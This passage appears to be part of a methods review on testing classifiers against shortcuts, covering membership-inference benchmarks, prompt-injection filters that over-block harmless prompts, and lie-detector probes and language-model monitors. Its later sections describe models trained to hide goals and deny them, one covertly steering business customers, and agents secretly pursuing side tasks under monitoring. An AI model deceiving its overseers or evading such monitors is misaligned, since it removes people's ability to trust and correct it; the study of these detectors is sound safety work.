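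| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (extracts from books) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Preprint extracts, before and after a cut-off | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Whole preprints, all earlier ones against one month | members found | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Whole preprints, one month against the next | members found | 2.5% | 2.7% |
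| LAION-MI (pictures with captions) | members found | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | members found | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, dates alone were enough to find 52.3% of the members, which is already more than the best attack found.

In the two tests with whole preprints, narrowing the time gap removed most of the cue but left hardly any evidence that the attack works. In the first test, the non-members were papers from March 2023 and the members were all the earlier papers in a training collection. The baseline guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it found 10.6% of the members with no false positives. In the second, the members all came from February 2023. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain the terms "GPT-4", a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", which refers to a conference whose submission deadline fell in the same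 month. Words that identify members were much weaker cues than these terms, which identify non-members. The baseline's 2.7% is barely better than the attack's 2.5%, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild this dataset because the original is not public.

LAION-MI's makers tried to remove the differences between members and non-members instead. They translated foreign captions into English, filtered the images the way the training set had been filtered, and kept a subset in which a classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart on average. A few unusual captions still identified members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack's score depends only on the texts it ranks as most likely to be members, so a few such captions can determine the result.

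Das and colleagues' baseline succeeded on BookMIA partly by recognising authors or their characters. When the team made sure that no author appeared in both its training and test data, its AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below that of the published attack.

Das and colleagues conclude that such tests provide no evidence about whether a model reveals its training data. When a blind baseline wins, it shows that the attacks could have reached the same score without the model, but not that they actually rely on dates. An earlier experiment that Das and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence of this reliance, because attacks did better the later the non-members had been written.

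### What a proof of membership would need

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on somebody's data, argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem for someone who wants to prove a case in court. Suppose a newspaper claims that a company trained a model on article x. Its evidence is convincing only if the test would rarely accuse a model that had not trained on x. The relevant false-positive rate is

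FPR = Pr [T(f, x) ∈ S], with f trained on D₀,

where D₀ is the company's training data without x, f is a model trained on it, T is the test's measurement (such as how badly f predicts x) and S is the range of values that count as evidence. The article is fixed in this formula and the model varies. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to train the model again and again without x, which outsiders cannot do and which would be extremely expensive even for the company.

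Researchers usually keep the one existing model and run the test on other articles instead, which measures something different from the true false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article that half of all models would predict perfectly even without having trained on it, while no model predicts any other unseen article well. Testing on other articles would then give a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

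Choosing the other articles more carefully only partly helps. Articles from just after the model's cut-off date resemble those from just before it, but a test that uses them can support a claim only about that short period. The company may also have collected the newspaper's pages a year earlier, in which case none of the articles from just before the cut-off are members.

Unpublished drafts have the same author and subject as the published text, but using them as non-members can still lead to false accusations, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign higher probability to sentences about Harry Potter than to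 the same sentences about Leo Osborne. The test would then wrongly accuse the company of training on the books.

The researchers do accept tests in which the owner creates the non-members beforehand. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page, where no reader is likely to see or quote it. Later it ranks all N possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. If the model did not train on the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to come out near the top, so

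the chance that it is among the first k is at most k/N.

The numbers that the newspaper did not draw are properly sampled non-members, so if the number it drew ranks in the top 1%, that is evidence with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence hidden statistical watermarks in the text and cases in which a model reproduces a long passage word for word. Someone whose unmarked work is already online can use only word-for-word reproduction.

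Their argument concerns proof about a particular commercial model. Researchers can still compare attacks on open models such as Pythia, whose training data was split in a known way. The error rates they measure apply to those models and that data, so the newspaper could not simply assume the same rates for a different model.

### Membership benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some later benchmarks have the same problem. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran a similar check on newer text collections and on picture collections. They trained a small classifier on simple measurements of each item, such as the textures in a picture.

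| Benchmark | Best published attack (AUROC) | Blind baseline (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA, longer texts | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA, Flickr photographs | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA, DALL-E pictures | 0.840 | 0.999 |

WikiMIA-24, introduced in 2025, fails the check as badly as possible. WikiMIA-hard, from the same year, comes close to passing, and the best attack on it scores only 0.640. On the longer texts of VL-MIA, the attack beats the baseline, but its score of 0.993 is much less impressive given that the baseline scores 0.955 without using the model.

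LAION-MI passed this time, since the baseline found 1.1% of its members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about what guessing would give. Emelyanov and colleagues tested the images, whereas Das and colleagues had tested the captions, so a benchmark can be clean in one part of its input and not in another.

If researchers cannot obtain comparable non-members, they can at least report how much better an attack does than a blind baseline. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested whether whole tables had been in the training data of models that make predictions from tables. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on another model that had trained on none of the tables. For SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the blind model. For Real-TabPFN-2.5, the figures were 0.54 and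 0.56, so there was no sign of membership.

The baseline score of 0.69 means that the member tables differ noticeably from the others. Without it, a reader would have credited the whole 0.99 to membership. The gap of 0.30 is good evidence that SAP-RPT-1-OSS retains traces of its training tables, but it doesn't measure those traces alone, because the two models differ in other ways and one may respond more strongly to the same surface differences. Smaller gaps need more caution. For a third model, TabDPT, the gap was 0.08 with one classifier and slightly below zero with another.

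### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its developer's. Developers often put a filter in front of the model, a small classifier that blocks prompts it labels as attacks. Its negatives are everything else that people might type, including a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning message. Words such as "ignore" are common in collections of attacks and rarer in the harmless prompts that filters usually train on, so a filter can learn to treat these words as signs of an attack.

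In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a set of near-miss negatives called NotInject to test for this. They compared how often each word occurs in attacks and in harmless prompts to make a list of trigger words, which three people with security expertise checked. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of 113 trigger words. Four open-source filters each blocked more than 40% of these prompts.

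NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a filter that lets everything through would score 100%. This means 50% is not a meaningful baseline, though Li and Liu describe 60% as close to random guessing. Two other systems, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, did well on NotInject but were worse at recognising attacks.

Li and Liu also trained their own filter. They ran each token in its vocabulary individually through a first version to find the ones it mistook for attacks, then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and added them to the training data. The new filter averaged more than 83% across harmless prompts, attacks and NotInject. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the NotInject prompts, so the test could not show whether the improvement extends to prompts that people write.

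To separate the effect of the trigger words from that of the prompts around them, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, took the 113 NotInject prompts with three trigger words and ran them again with the words removed. These are the shares of harmless prompts that five filters blocked:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
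|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for most of the difference between the first two columns for ProtectAIv2, but only about a fifth of it for LakeraGuard. Something else about these prompts must also cause LakeraGuard to flag them, which could be their subject, the style of the language model that wrote them, or the gaps left by the missing words. Deepset blocks most harmless prompts whatever they contain, so a test that used only prompts with trigger words would have made the words look like the cause.

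The LakeraGuard figure contradicts the 2024 study, in which that filter handled trigger words well. Part of the difference could come from changes to LakeraGuard, a commercial service that its owner can change at any time, or from the later study's use of only the prompts with three trigger words.

### Prompts written for the test and prompts from real use

NotInject's prompts were written specifically to test filters. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared such prompts with naturally occurring ones. They wrote 600 harmless prompts that resemble attacks and took another 872 from public collections, including one of real conversations with chatbots, using a topic filter to select prompts that mention security, instructions or similar matters. Two people independently checked 200 of the prompts and agreed in 199 cases about whether the prompt was harmless, so wrong labels cannot explain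 much of the results.

Their best filter, based on the model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on its ordinary test. It blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test, but 48% of the written prompts and 31% of those from public collections. The researchers then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained. The table gives average false-positive rates over five training runs.

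| Filter | Training data | Written prompts | Prompts from public collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | original | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| DeBERTa | with extra harmless prompts | 0.1% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | original | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DistilBERT | with extra harmless prompts | 1.2% | 39.0% |

A developer who tested only on written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. The extra training prompts resembled the written ones, and the filters learned to accept that kind of prompt. A network fails in the same way when it learns to reject the negatives it trained on but hardly improves on other categories. Increasing the extra prompts from 100 to 419 did not help with the public collections. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts similar to those in the public collections, so the result does not rule out fixing the problem with more training data.

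Changing the threshold did not fix the problem either. For DeBERTa, the best threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher still blocked 23% of the public prompts on average. In one training run, the filter scored about a third of all 1,472 harmless prompts above 0.9, so these were not borderline cases.

Part of the cue was grammatical. DeBERTa blocked 59% of the public prompts that contained a phrase such as "act as a" or told the model to run something, and 25% of the rest. The prompt's source also mattered. DeBERTa blocked 37% of the prompts from the chatbot conversations but only 5% of those from a collection called Dolly. Its training data had included reworded prompts from Dolly but not the chatbot collection.

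Suspicious words and phrases reveal little about intent. A simple list of them caught 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in the difficult one.

None of these rates is an estimate for everyday use, because the topic filter was designed to pick difficult prompts. They would matter most in an assistant for programmers or security staff. Even the 1.2% rate on ordinary prompts would be a burden when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be genuine.

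### Why honest and deceptive examples are hard to label

People can agree that a prompt is harmless by reading it, but reading a language model's output is not enough to tell whether it is a lie. Many lie detectors for language models are probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. A probe might in principle catch a lie that nobody could recognise from the words. Its negatives include true answers, honest mistakes and fiction.

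Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test deception detectors. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model pursues a goal by trying to make somebody believe something false. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

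Behaviour that misleads people may not be strategic. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may intend to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Researchers have trained models to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Such a model is probably following a learned reflex, and a probe that detects this reflex might miss a planned lie. Telling the two apart takes further experiments, such as changing what the listener knows and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

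Role-play is another difficulty. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a guard who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, which MASK would label a lie. But the model also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often said an AI researcher. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so its answer is only weak evidence of how it understood the scene when it answered the President.

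A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini really treats this as true, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, although anyone who knows which model is running might label it a lie.

Honest examples are no easier to confirm. Researchers sometimes label a response as deceptive if the model's written reasoning mentions a plan to deceive, and as honest if it doesn't. If a model lies without writing down its plan, its response is labeled honest. A probe that correctly detects the lie is then scored as making a false positive, while a probe that responds only to written mentions of deception gets a perfect score. Asking the model afterwards whether it lied doesn't solve this, because a model that is keeping up a lie will deny it.

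Smith and colleagues consider a simpler target, statements that a model makes but believes are false. Examples are easier to produce because the model need not intend to mislead anyone. But the researcher still has to know what the model believes and decide whether to count statements it makes while playing a role.

### Probes that go by the role or the instruction

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, chose a definition that settles the question of role-play. They call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. A model playing a conspiracy theorist therefore lies when it states that the Moon landing was staged. Their reason is practical, since a user reads the same falsehood whatever caused it.

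The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This version of the test has an obvious cue, because an instruction to play a character precedes every false answer and no true one. They therefore made a second version in which both answers come after the same character instruction. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially on the second version.

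To find out what the probes were responding to, they built three more tests. Each one reverses a link that usually holds between truth and something else:

| Possible cue | How the test reverses it |
|---|---|
| The true answer is usually the more likely one | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false one |
| The speaker usually believes what is true | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
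| The true answer usually follows the instructions | The model must put 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)" and "[11]" |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A probe that scores "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" seems to detect whether the model is following instructions.

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the definition of lying. If only attempts to mislead count as lies, a probe is arguably right not to flag a flat-earther in a story, or should judge statements by Nora's beliefs when the model speaks as Nora. This argument doesn't apply to the square-bracket case, because nobody in that conversation believes that 7 + 6 is 11.

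The researchers also trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which an answer conflicts with the instructions. It passed all three tests and separated truths from falsehoods best overall. Since the same team designed the probe and the tests, other teams would need to check it for cues that these tests don't cover.

### The FIBS probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They avoid the question of intent by looking for statements the model believes to be false. Their training data, FIBS, consists of 163,016 conversations that themselves establish what is true, for example because a tool has just reported it.

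Many of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the dataset includes both "Yes" and "No" replies after honest and dishonest answers. "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and true after an honest one, and "No" is the reverse. A probe therefore cannot succeed by relying only on the reply or only on whether the earlier answer was false. The researchers also balanced true and false examples and controlled for conversation length. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

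The probes were tested on AI agents working in simulated computer environments. Some agents had only an ordinary task, while others were also told to carry out a second task in secret. The positives were the steps an agent took once it had begun its secret task. The negatives were every step of the ordinary agents and the earlier steps of the secretive ones. Including those earlier steps was a careful choice, because they share the secret instructions with the positives, so a probe that merely recognised the instructions would raise false alarms.

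The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena test collection and 0.980 on BashArena. The best language-model monitors, which judged the same agents from the text of their actions, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, at a fraction of the cost. The monitors could not read the agents' private reasoning, and access to it might have helped them.

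Other tests used lies that nobody could identify from the text, told by models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. In one such comparison, a probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe had been trained on lies that can be identified from the conversation, so its success on a different kind of lie is evidence that it detects more than wording.

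The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the probe.

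The labelling problem may also explain the score of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model did not believe it had the hidden goal in that setting, which would make its denials honest and the labels wrong. As evidence, they report that the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

Another model had learned to steer business customers towards a particular company but behave normally with users of a free version. Its probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the denials made to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would therefore have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users.

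The researchers acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice. In the long BashArena sessions, asking generally whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for produced too many false alarms. They had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, and an operator would not always know which question to ask. The negative examples came from agents that were doing their assigned work or had not yet begun the secret task. The test gives no separate false-positive rate for agents that make honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file.

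## Building the set of negatives and checking it for shortcuts

Testers can avoid many gaps in the set of negatives, such as a lack of burgers or honest mistakes, by building the set in a fixed order and checking for a sign of trouble at each step.

| Step | What the testers choose | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The inputs and the error rate that the score must support | Two readers disagree about whether an input is in scope |
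| 2. List the categories met in use | Where the list comes from | Real inputs keep arriving that fit nothing on the list |
| 3. Add near-miss negatives | Which cues to suspect | Reviewers find that some of the negatives are really targets |
| 4. Match targets and negatives | Which of length, source, date and format to equalise | A program that sees only the matched property still beats chance |
| 5. Hold back whole categories | How to draw them | Developers retrain after seeing the results, then reuse the same categories |
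| 6. Run blind baselines | What to conceal from the baseline | Its score is far from chance, above or below |
| 7. Report each category separately | How finely to divide the negatives | A good average includes a common category with a high error rate |

### Listing the categories

The best source for the list is a random sample of real inputs, which the testers sort into categories by hand. They can also use the sample to estimate what share of inputs belong to categories it missed. By the Good-Turing estimate, this share is roughly the number of categories that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If 15 categories occur exactly once among 500 negatives, about 3% of future negatives will belong to categories missing from the list.

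If the estimate is 20%, the testers need a larger sample to lower it. Broader categories would also lower it, but a category called "snacks" would mix tacos, which a hot-dog detector may well accept, with crisps, which it almost certainly won't. Before launch there are no real inputs, so developers have to use a sample from a similar service and repeat the count later.

### Near-miss negatives and matched targets

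For each cue that testers suspect a classifier uses as a shortcut, they need negatives that have the cue and targets that lack it. If a hot dog detector might rely on red trays, for example, the test needs burgers in red trays and hot dogs on white plates. Without the hot dogs on white plates, a detector that requires both a sausage and a red tray would pass.

Some cues are hard to guess in advance. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese test of spatial reasoning whose makers took sentences from novels and essays and replaced location words, for example "inside" with "outside". Annotators judged whether each changed sentence still made sense. Simple models did as well as humans, which was implausible for such a difficult task, so the makers started searching for words associated with one label.

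Coverage and productivity help to rank such words. Coverage is the number of test items that contain the word, and productivity is the share of those items that have the word's most common label. Suppose a word occurs in 400 of 10,000 sentences and 90% of those are labelled "wrong". If the two labels are equally common, a model that answers "wrong" whenever it sees the word and guesses everywhere else gets about 160 more answers correct than by guessing alone, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Jin and colleagues warn that deleting the sentences that contain one cue sometimes introduces another.

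Length, source, date and format are likely cues whenever the targets come from one place and the negatives from another. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, examined length in fake-news and sarcasm detection. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A language model trained on part of it had an F1 of 0.929 on the rest. On Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, both kinds average about 160 to 170 words. There the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half of them were real. (The paper gives an F1 of 0.005, averaged over the two categories. That seems to be the figure for real articles alone, and the counts imply an average of about 0.34.)

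Haroon concludes that the model had learned to call long articles fake, which is plausible but unproven. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained, F1 fell only to 0.922. Either the model hardly needed length, or the cut left enough of a length difference to use, since a 35-word article is still shorter than a 50-word one. The average lengths also exaggerate the difference between real and fake articles. Half of all the articles have at most 39 tokens (words or parts of words), so a minority of very long fakes must account for much of it. Haroon could have tested the conclusion further with little extra work by training a baseline on word counts alone and running the trained model on Notri-Fact articles cut to 35 words.

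The evidence on sarcasm is weaker. A model trained on forum posts had an F1 of 0.788 on other forum posts and 0.642 on tweets. For training on tweets and testing on forum posts, the paper reports a near-total collapse in one place and a run that failed for technical reasons in another, so that result is unreliable. Length is very unlikely to have been the cue for a model trained on the tweets, because ironic and ordinary tweets both average about 14 words.

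To match on length, testers can sort both groups into narrow length bands and keep the same number from each group in every band, because equal averages are not enough. To match on source and date, they can draw both groups from the same outlets in the same months.

Matching makes the test less representative when the cue is associated with the category in the world and not just in the sample, a distinction that Steinmann and colleagues draw. If hot dogs come in trays more often than salads do, a matched test contains a higher proportion of salads in trays than the app will receive, so its overall error rate will differ from the rate in use. The testers can use the matched set to look for shortcuts and a random sample of real inputs to estimate error rates.

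### Keeping whole categories out of training

Suppose the developers keep 20 categories of negatives out of training. They decide that a category fools the detector if the detector accepts more than 5% of it, and none of the 20 does. If a share s of all categories would fool the detector, the chance that 20 randomly drawn ones include none of them is

(1 − s)²⁰.

This chance drops to 5% when s = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 14% of categories would fool the detector. Here are the same bounds for other numbers of held-back categories:

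| Categories held back | Upper bound if none fools the detector | Upper bound if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

The 14% bound holds only if the developers drew the 20 held-out categories at random from those met in use. It is unjustified if they held out whichever categories they happened to have photographs of. Categories that nobody has listed could not have been drawn, and they are probably stranger than the listed ones. More photographs of the same 20 categories would not tighten the bound.

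The 14% is also a share of categories, not of inputs, and those categories could include the most common one. To bound the share of inputs, developers can draw 20 negatives at random from ordinary use and hold back the category of each, counting a category twice if it is drawn twice.

Names can mislead as well. If "cheeseburger" is held back while "burger" stays in training, the detector has in effect seen the category.

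### When a blind baseline fails

Options-only classifiers, pixel statistics and date rules are all blind baselines, and each has exposed a cue in some benchmark. When a blind baseline finds no cue, the result is much harder to interpret.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The researchers added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair of words gave away the label:

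| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | implied | neutral | contradicted |
| C in the premise | contradicted | implied | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradicted | implied |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a baseline given only one of the code words can't use it to predict the label. But a model given both can label every example correctly without using the meaning of either sentence.

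Something similar happens in real data. On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. In one of them, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". Children near a camera were usually smiling in similar training examples, so the model correctly answered "contradicted", although a person could not tell that from the noun alone.

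*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a newer and more extreme example. It examines benchmarks in which a language model judge must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's makers had caused each failure by injecting an error at a chosen step. A rule that always picked one of the last two steps was right in only 2 runs. Another rule picked the last step that had any written reasoning, without reading it, and was right in 310, because the steps after an injected error contained no reasoning. A tester who tried only the first rule would have missed this shortcut.

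In other benchmarks of this kind, position is a strong cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested position rules on 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. Many failures have no single decisive step. Their labels tend to mark the point where the agent gave up, so always guessing the last step is nearly always right. When the researchers kept only failures whose decisive step they could verify by replaying the run, the accuracy of the position rules fell to near chance.

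### Hard negatives that a text-only model can spot

Testers sometimes filter a benchmark until a blind baseline fails. SugarCrepe is a well-documented example of this method's limits. It tests whether vision-language models such as CLIP can choose the right caption for a picture over a hard negative, a caption that differs from the right one in a single detail.

Older benchmarks used simple rules to generate hard negatives, which produced captions like "Olives and grapes inside a plate". *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored the captions with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. Picking the higher-scoring caption beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

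For SugarCrepe, ChatGPT wrote more natural negatives, and people removed those that still fitted the picture. The researchers then measured how strongly each of two text-only models preferred the right caption in every example, and placed the examples on a grid by these two preferences. They discarded examples until each cell held as many as the opposite cell, where both preferences are reversed. This brought both models to about 50% accuracy.

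Most of the apparent benefit of training CLIP on negatives with swapped words depended on the older test's negatives. A model trained this way scored 94% on the older swap test, compared with 69% for ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's new swaps, the scores were 76% and 71%, while people scored 99.5%.

Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tried other text-only models on SugarCrepe in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. The "added object" column covers negatives that mention an extra object, such as a trash can beside the fire hydrant.

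| Model | Sees the picture | Added object | Average of all seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Grammar model used for the filtering | no | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| Related model from the same family | no | 96.6% | 68.5% |
| flan-t5-xl | no | 97.2% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-13B, total probability | no | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| LLaMA-13B, adjusted for length | no | 16.3% | 52.5% |
| Captioning model, given no picture | no | 97.8% | 82.4% |

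The filtering had removed little beyond what two particular models could detect. Caption length was one remaining cue. Adding an object makes a caption longer, and every extra word lowers its total probability, so LLaMA usually picked the shorter, correct caption. Adjusting for length reversed the preference and gave a score of 16.3%. A score this low is as clear a warning as a high one, because choosing the opposite caption each time would score 83.7%. The average of 52.5% looks harmless only because it combines this score with higher ones.

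These results don't show that CLIP used the same cues. With added objects, CLIP scored 20 points below the captioning model, so it can't have used those cues fully. With replaced objects, CLIP scored 90.9% and the captioning model 71.6%, so the pictures evidently helped.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend producing the right and wrong captions in the same way, either all by people or all by a model, and using several of each per picture. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), SugarCrepe++ adds a second right caption and gives credit only if both outrank the wrong one. Random guessing then succeeds one time in three instead of one in two. But if both right captions are shorter than the wrong one, ranking shorter captions higher still works.

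BenchMarker, an audit tool for multiple-choice tests, can help catch faults that a repair introduces. Besides checking for shortcuts, it searches the web for copies of each question and applies 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as requiring the options to fit the question grammatically. Balepur and colleagues compared its results with human judgments using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best language models scored 0.61 on shortcuts, 0.44 on online copies and 0.53 on writing errors. Because agreement is imperfect, people should check the questions it flags before deleting any.

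The tool found more than one right answer in 4% of questions in GoldenSwag, the cleaned version of HellaSwag, down from 18% in the original, but it found grammatical mismatches in 79%, up from 68%. When three language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to fix their writing errors, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the questions gained a new error.

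BenchMarker checks questions one at a time, so it can miss a cue that appears only across the whole set, such as a word that is slightly more common in right answers. Measuring coverage and productivity could reveal such a cue.

### When a blind baseline succeeds

A successful blind baseline proves that cues are enough to reach its score, but not that a model that sees the whole input relies on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used SNLI to test whether such models do, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose 300 examples that a simple model had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words and short phrases in both sentences. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct.

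One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". It contradicted the original premise, in which she walks the ox in a green field, but followed from a new premise in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

RoBERTa, a language model trained on the full SNLI examples, was right on 73% of the rewritten ones, so it mostly used the premise. Its accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradicted to implied but only 42% when it changed from neutral to implied, so the cues may still have influenced some of its answers.

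Xu and Gao ran a similar test on models that judge agent failures. They filled the empty reasoning fields after each injected error with plausible text, which made the final step of the run the last one with reasoning but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9, and none of their 361 previously correct answers moved to the final step. Before the change, both models had scored under 60%, far below the 99.7% they could have reached by always choosing the last step with reasoning.

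The same cue did little harm to some judges but greatly lowered the scores of those trained on the benchmark's own labels. Two small models, each trained twice, had scored at least 99.7%. The smaller one lost 98 and 99 points in its two versions, and the larger one lost 36 and 31. Only about 9 points of each drop could be due to the added text itself, since a classifier that could not use the cue lost that many.

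After moving a cue, testers should measure accuracy as well as how often the answers follow the cue. At most 8.4% of the trained judges' answers moved to the final step. Most of their wrong answers were other steps after the error, so counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

A contrast set is made by rewriting an example so that its label changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines one as a sample of inputs within a small distance of a given test input, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on the set if it labels every input correctly.

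Consistency is usefully stricter than accuracy. If two photographs show the same red tray on the same counter, one with a hot dog and one with a burger, a detector that relies only on the tray gives both the same answer. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, applied this idea to pictures with captions. An image generator edited one detail of a scene, such as the colour of a tin, and a language model wrote captions that differed in the same detail. Each test has two pictures and two captions, and the model scores all four combinations. It passes only if

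both matching scores > both mismatched scores.

Four scores can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of them meet this condition, so a model that gives random scores passes one time in six. A model that ignores the pictures never passes, because it gives a caption the same score with either picture. A model that ignores the captions likewise never passes. However, a model can still pass by using a cue that depends on both the picture and the caption, like the paired code words.

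Delisle and Perona tested 22 CLIP-style models that had done well on earlier benchmarks, and all of them scored at or below chance, which was one in six. A model can score below chance if it strongly prefers one caption or picture, because that makes a pass less likely than random scores would. Delisle and Perona attribute the earlier successes largely to unrelated differences between the pictures, since 97% of the pixels changed in earlier pairs and only 8% in theirs. But a smaller edit is also harder to notice, so the drop does not measure how much of the earlier scores came from those differences.

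Good pairs take a lot of work to make. One of the researchers inspected all 2,287 attempted edits and discarded 511 (22%), for example because another object had moved. Pairs also test only the details that somebody thought to change, so they cannot replace a random sample of real inputs.

### Separate results for each kind of negative

A single total can depend on how the testers mixed their examples. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time on AFTraj, a benchmark of 163 agent failures. The classifier cannot compare a turn with anything that came before it, yet the two tied:

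| Kind of failure | Number | One-turn classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected by the benchmark's makers | 108 | 65.7% | 48.1% |
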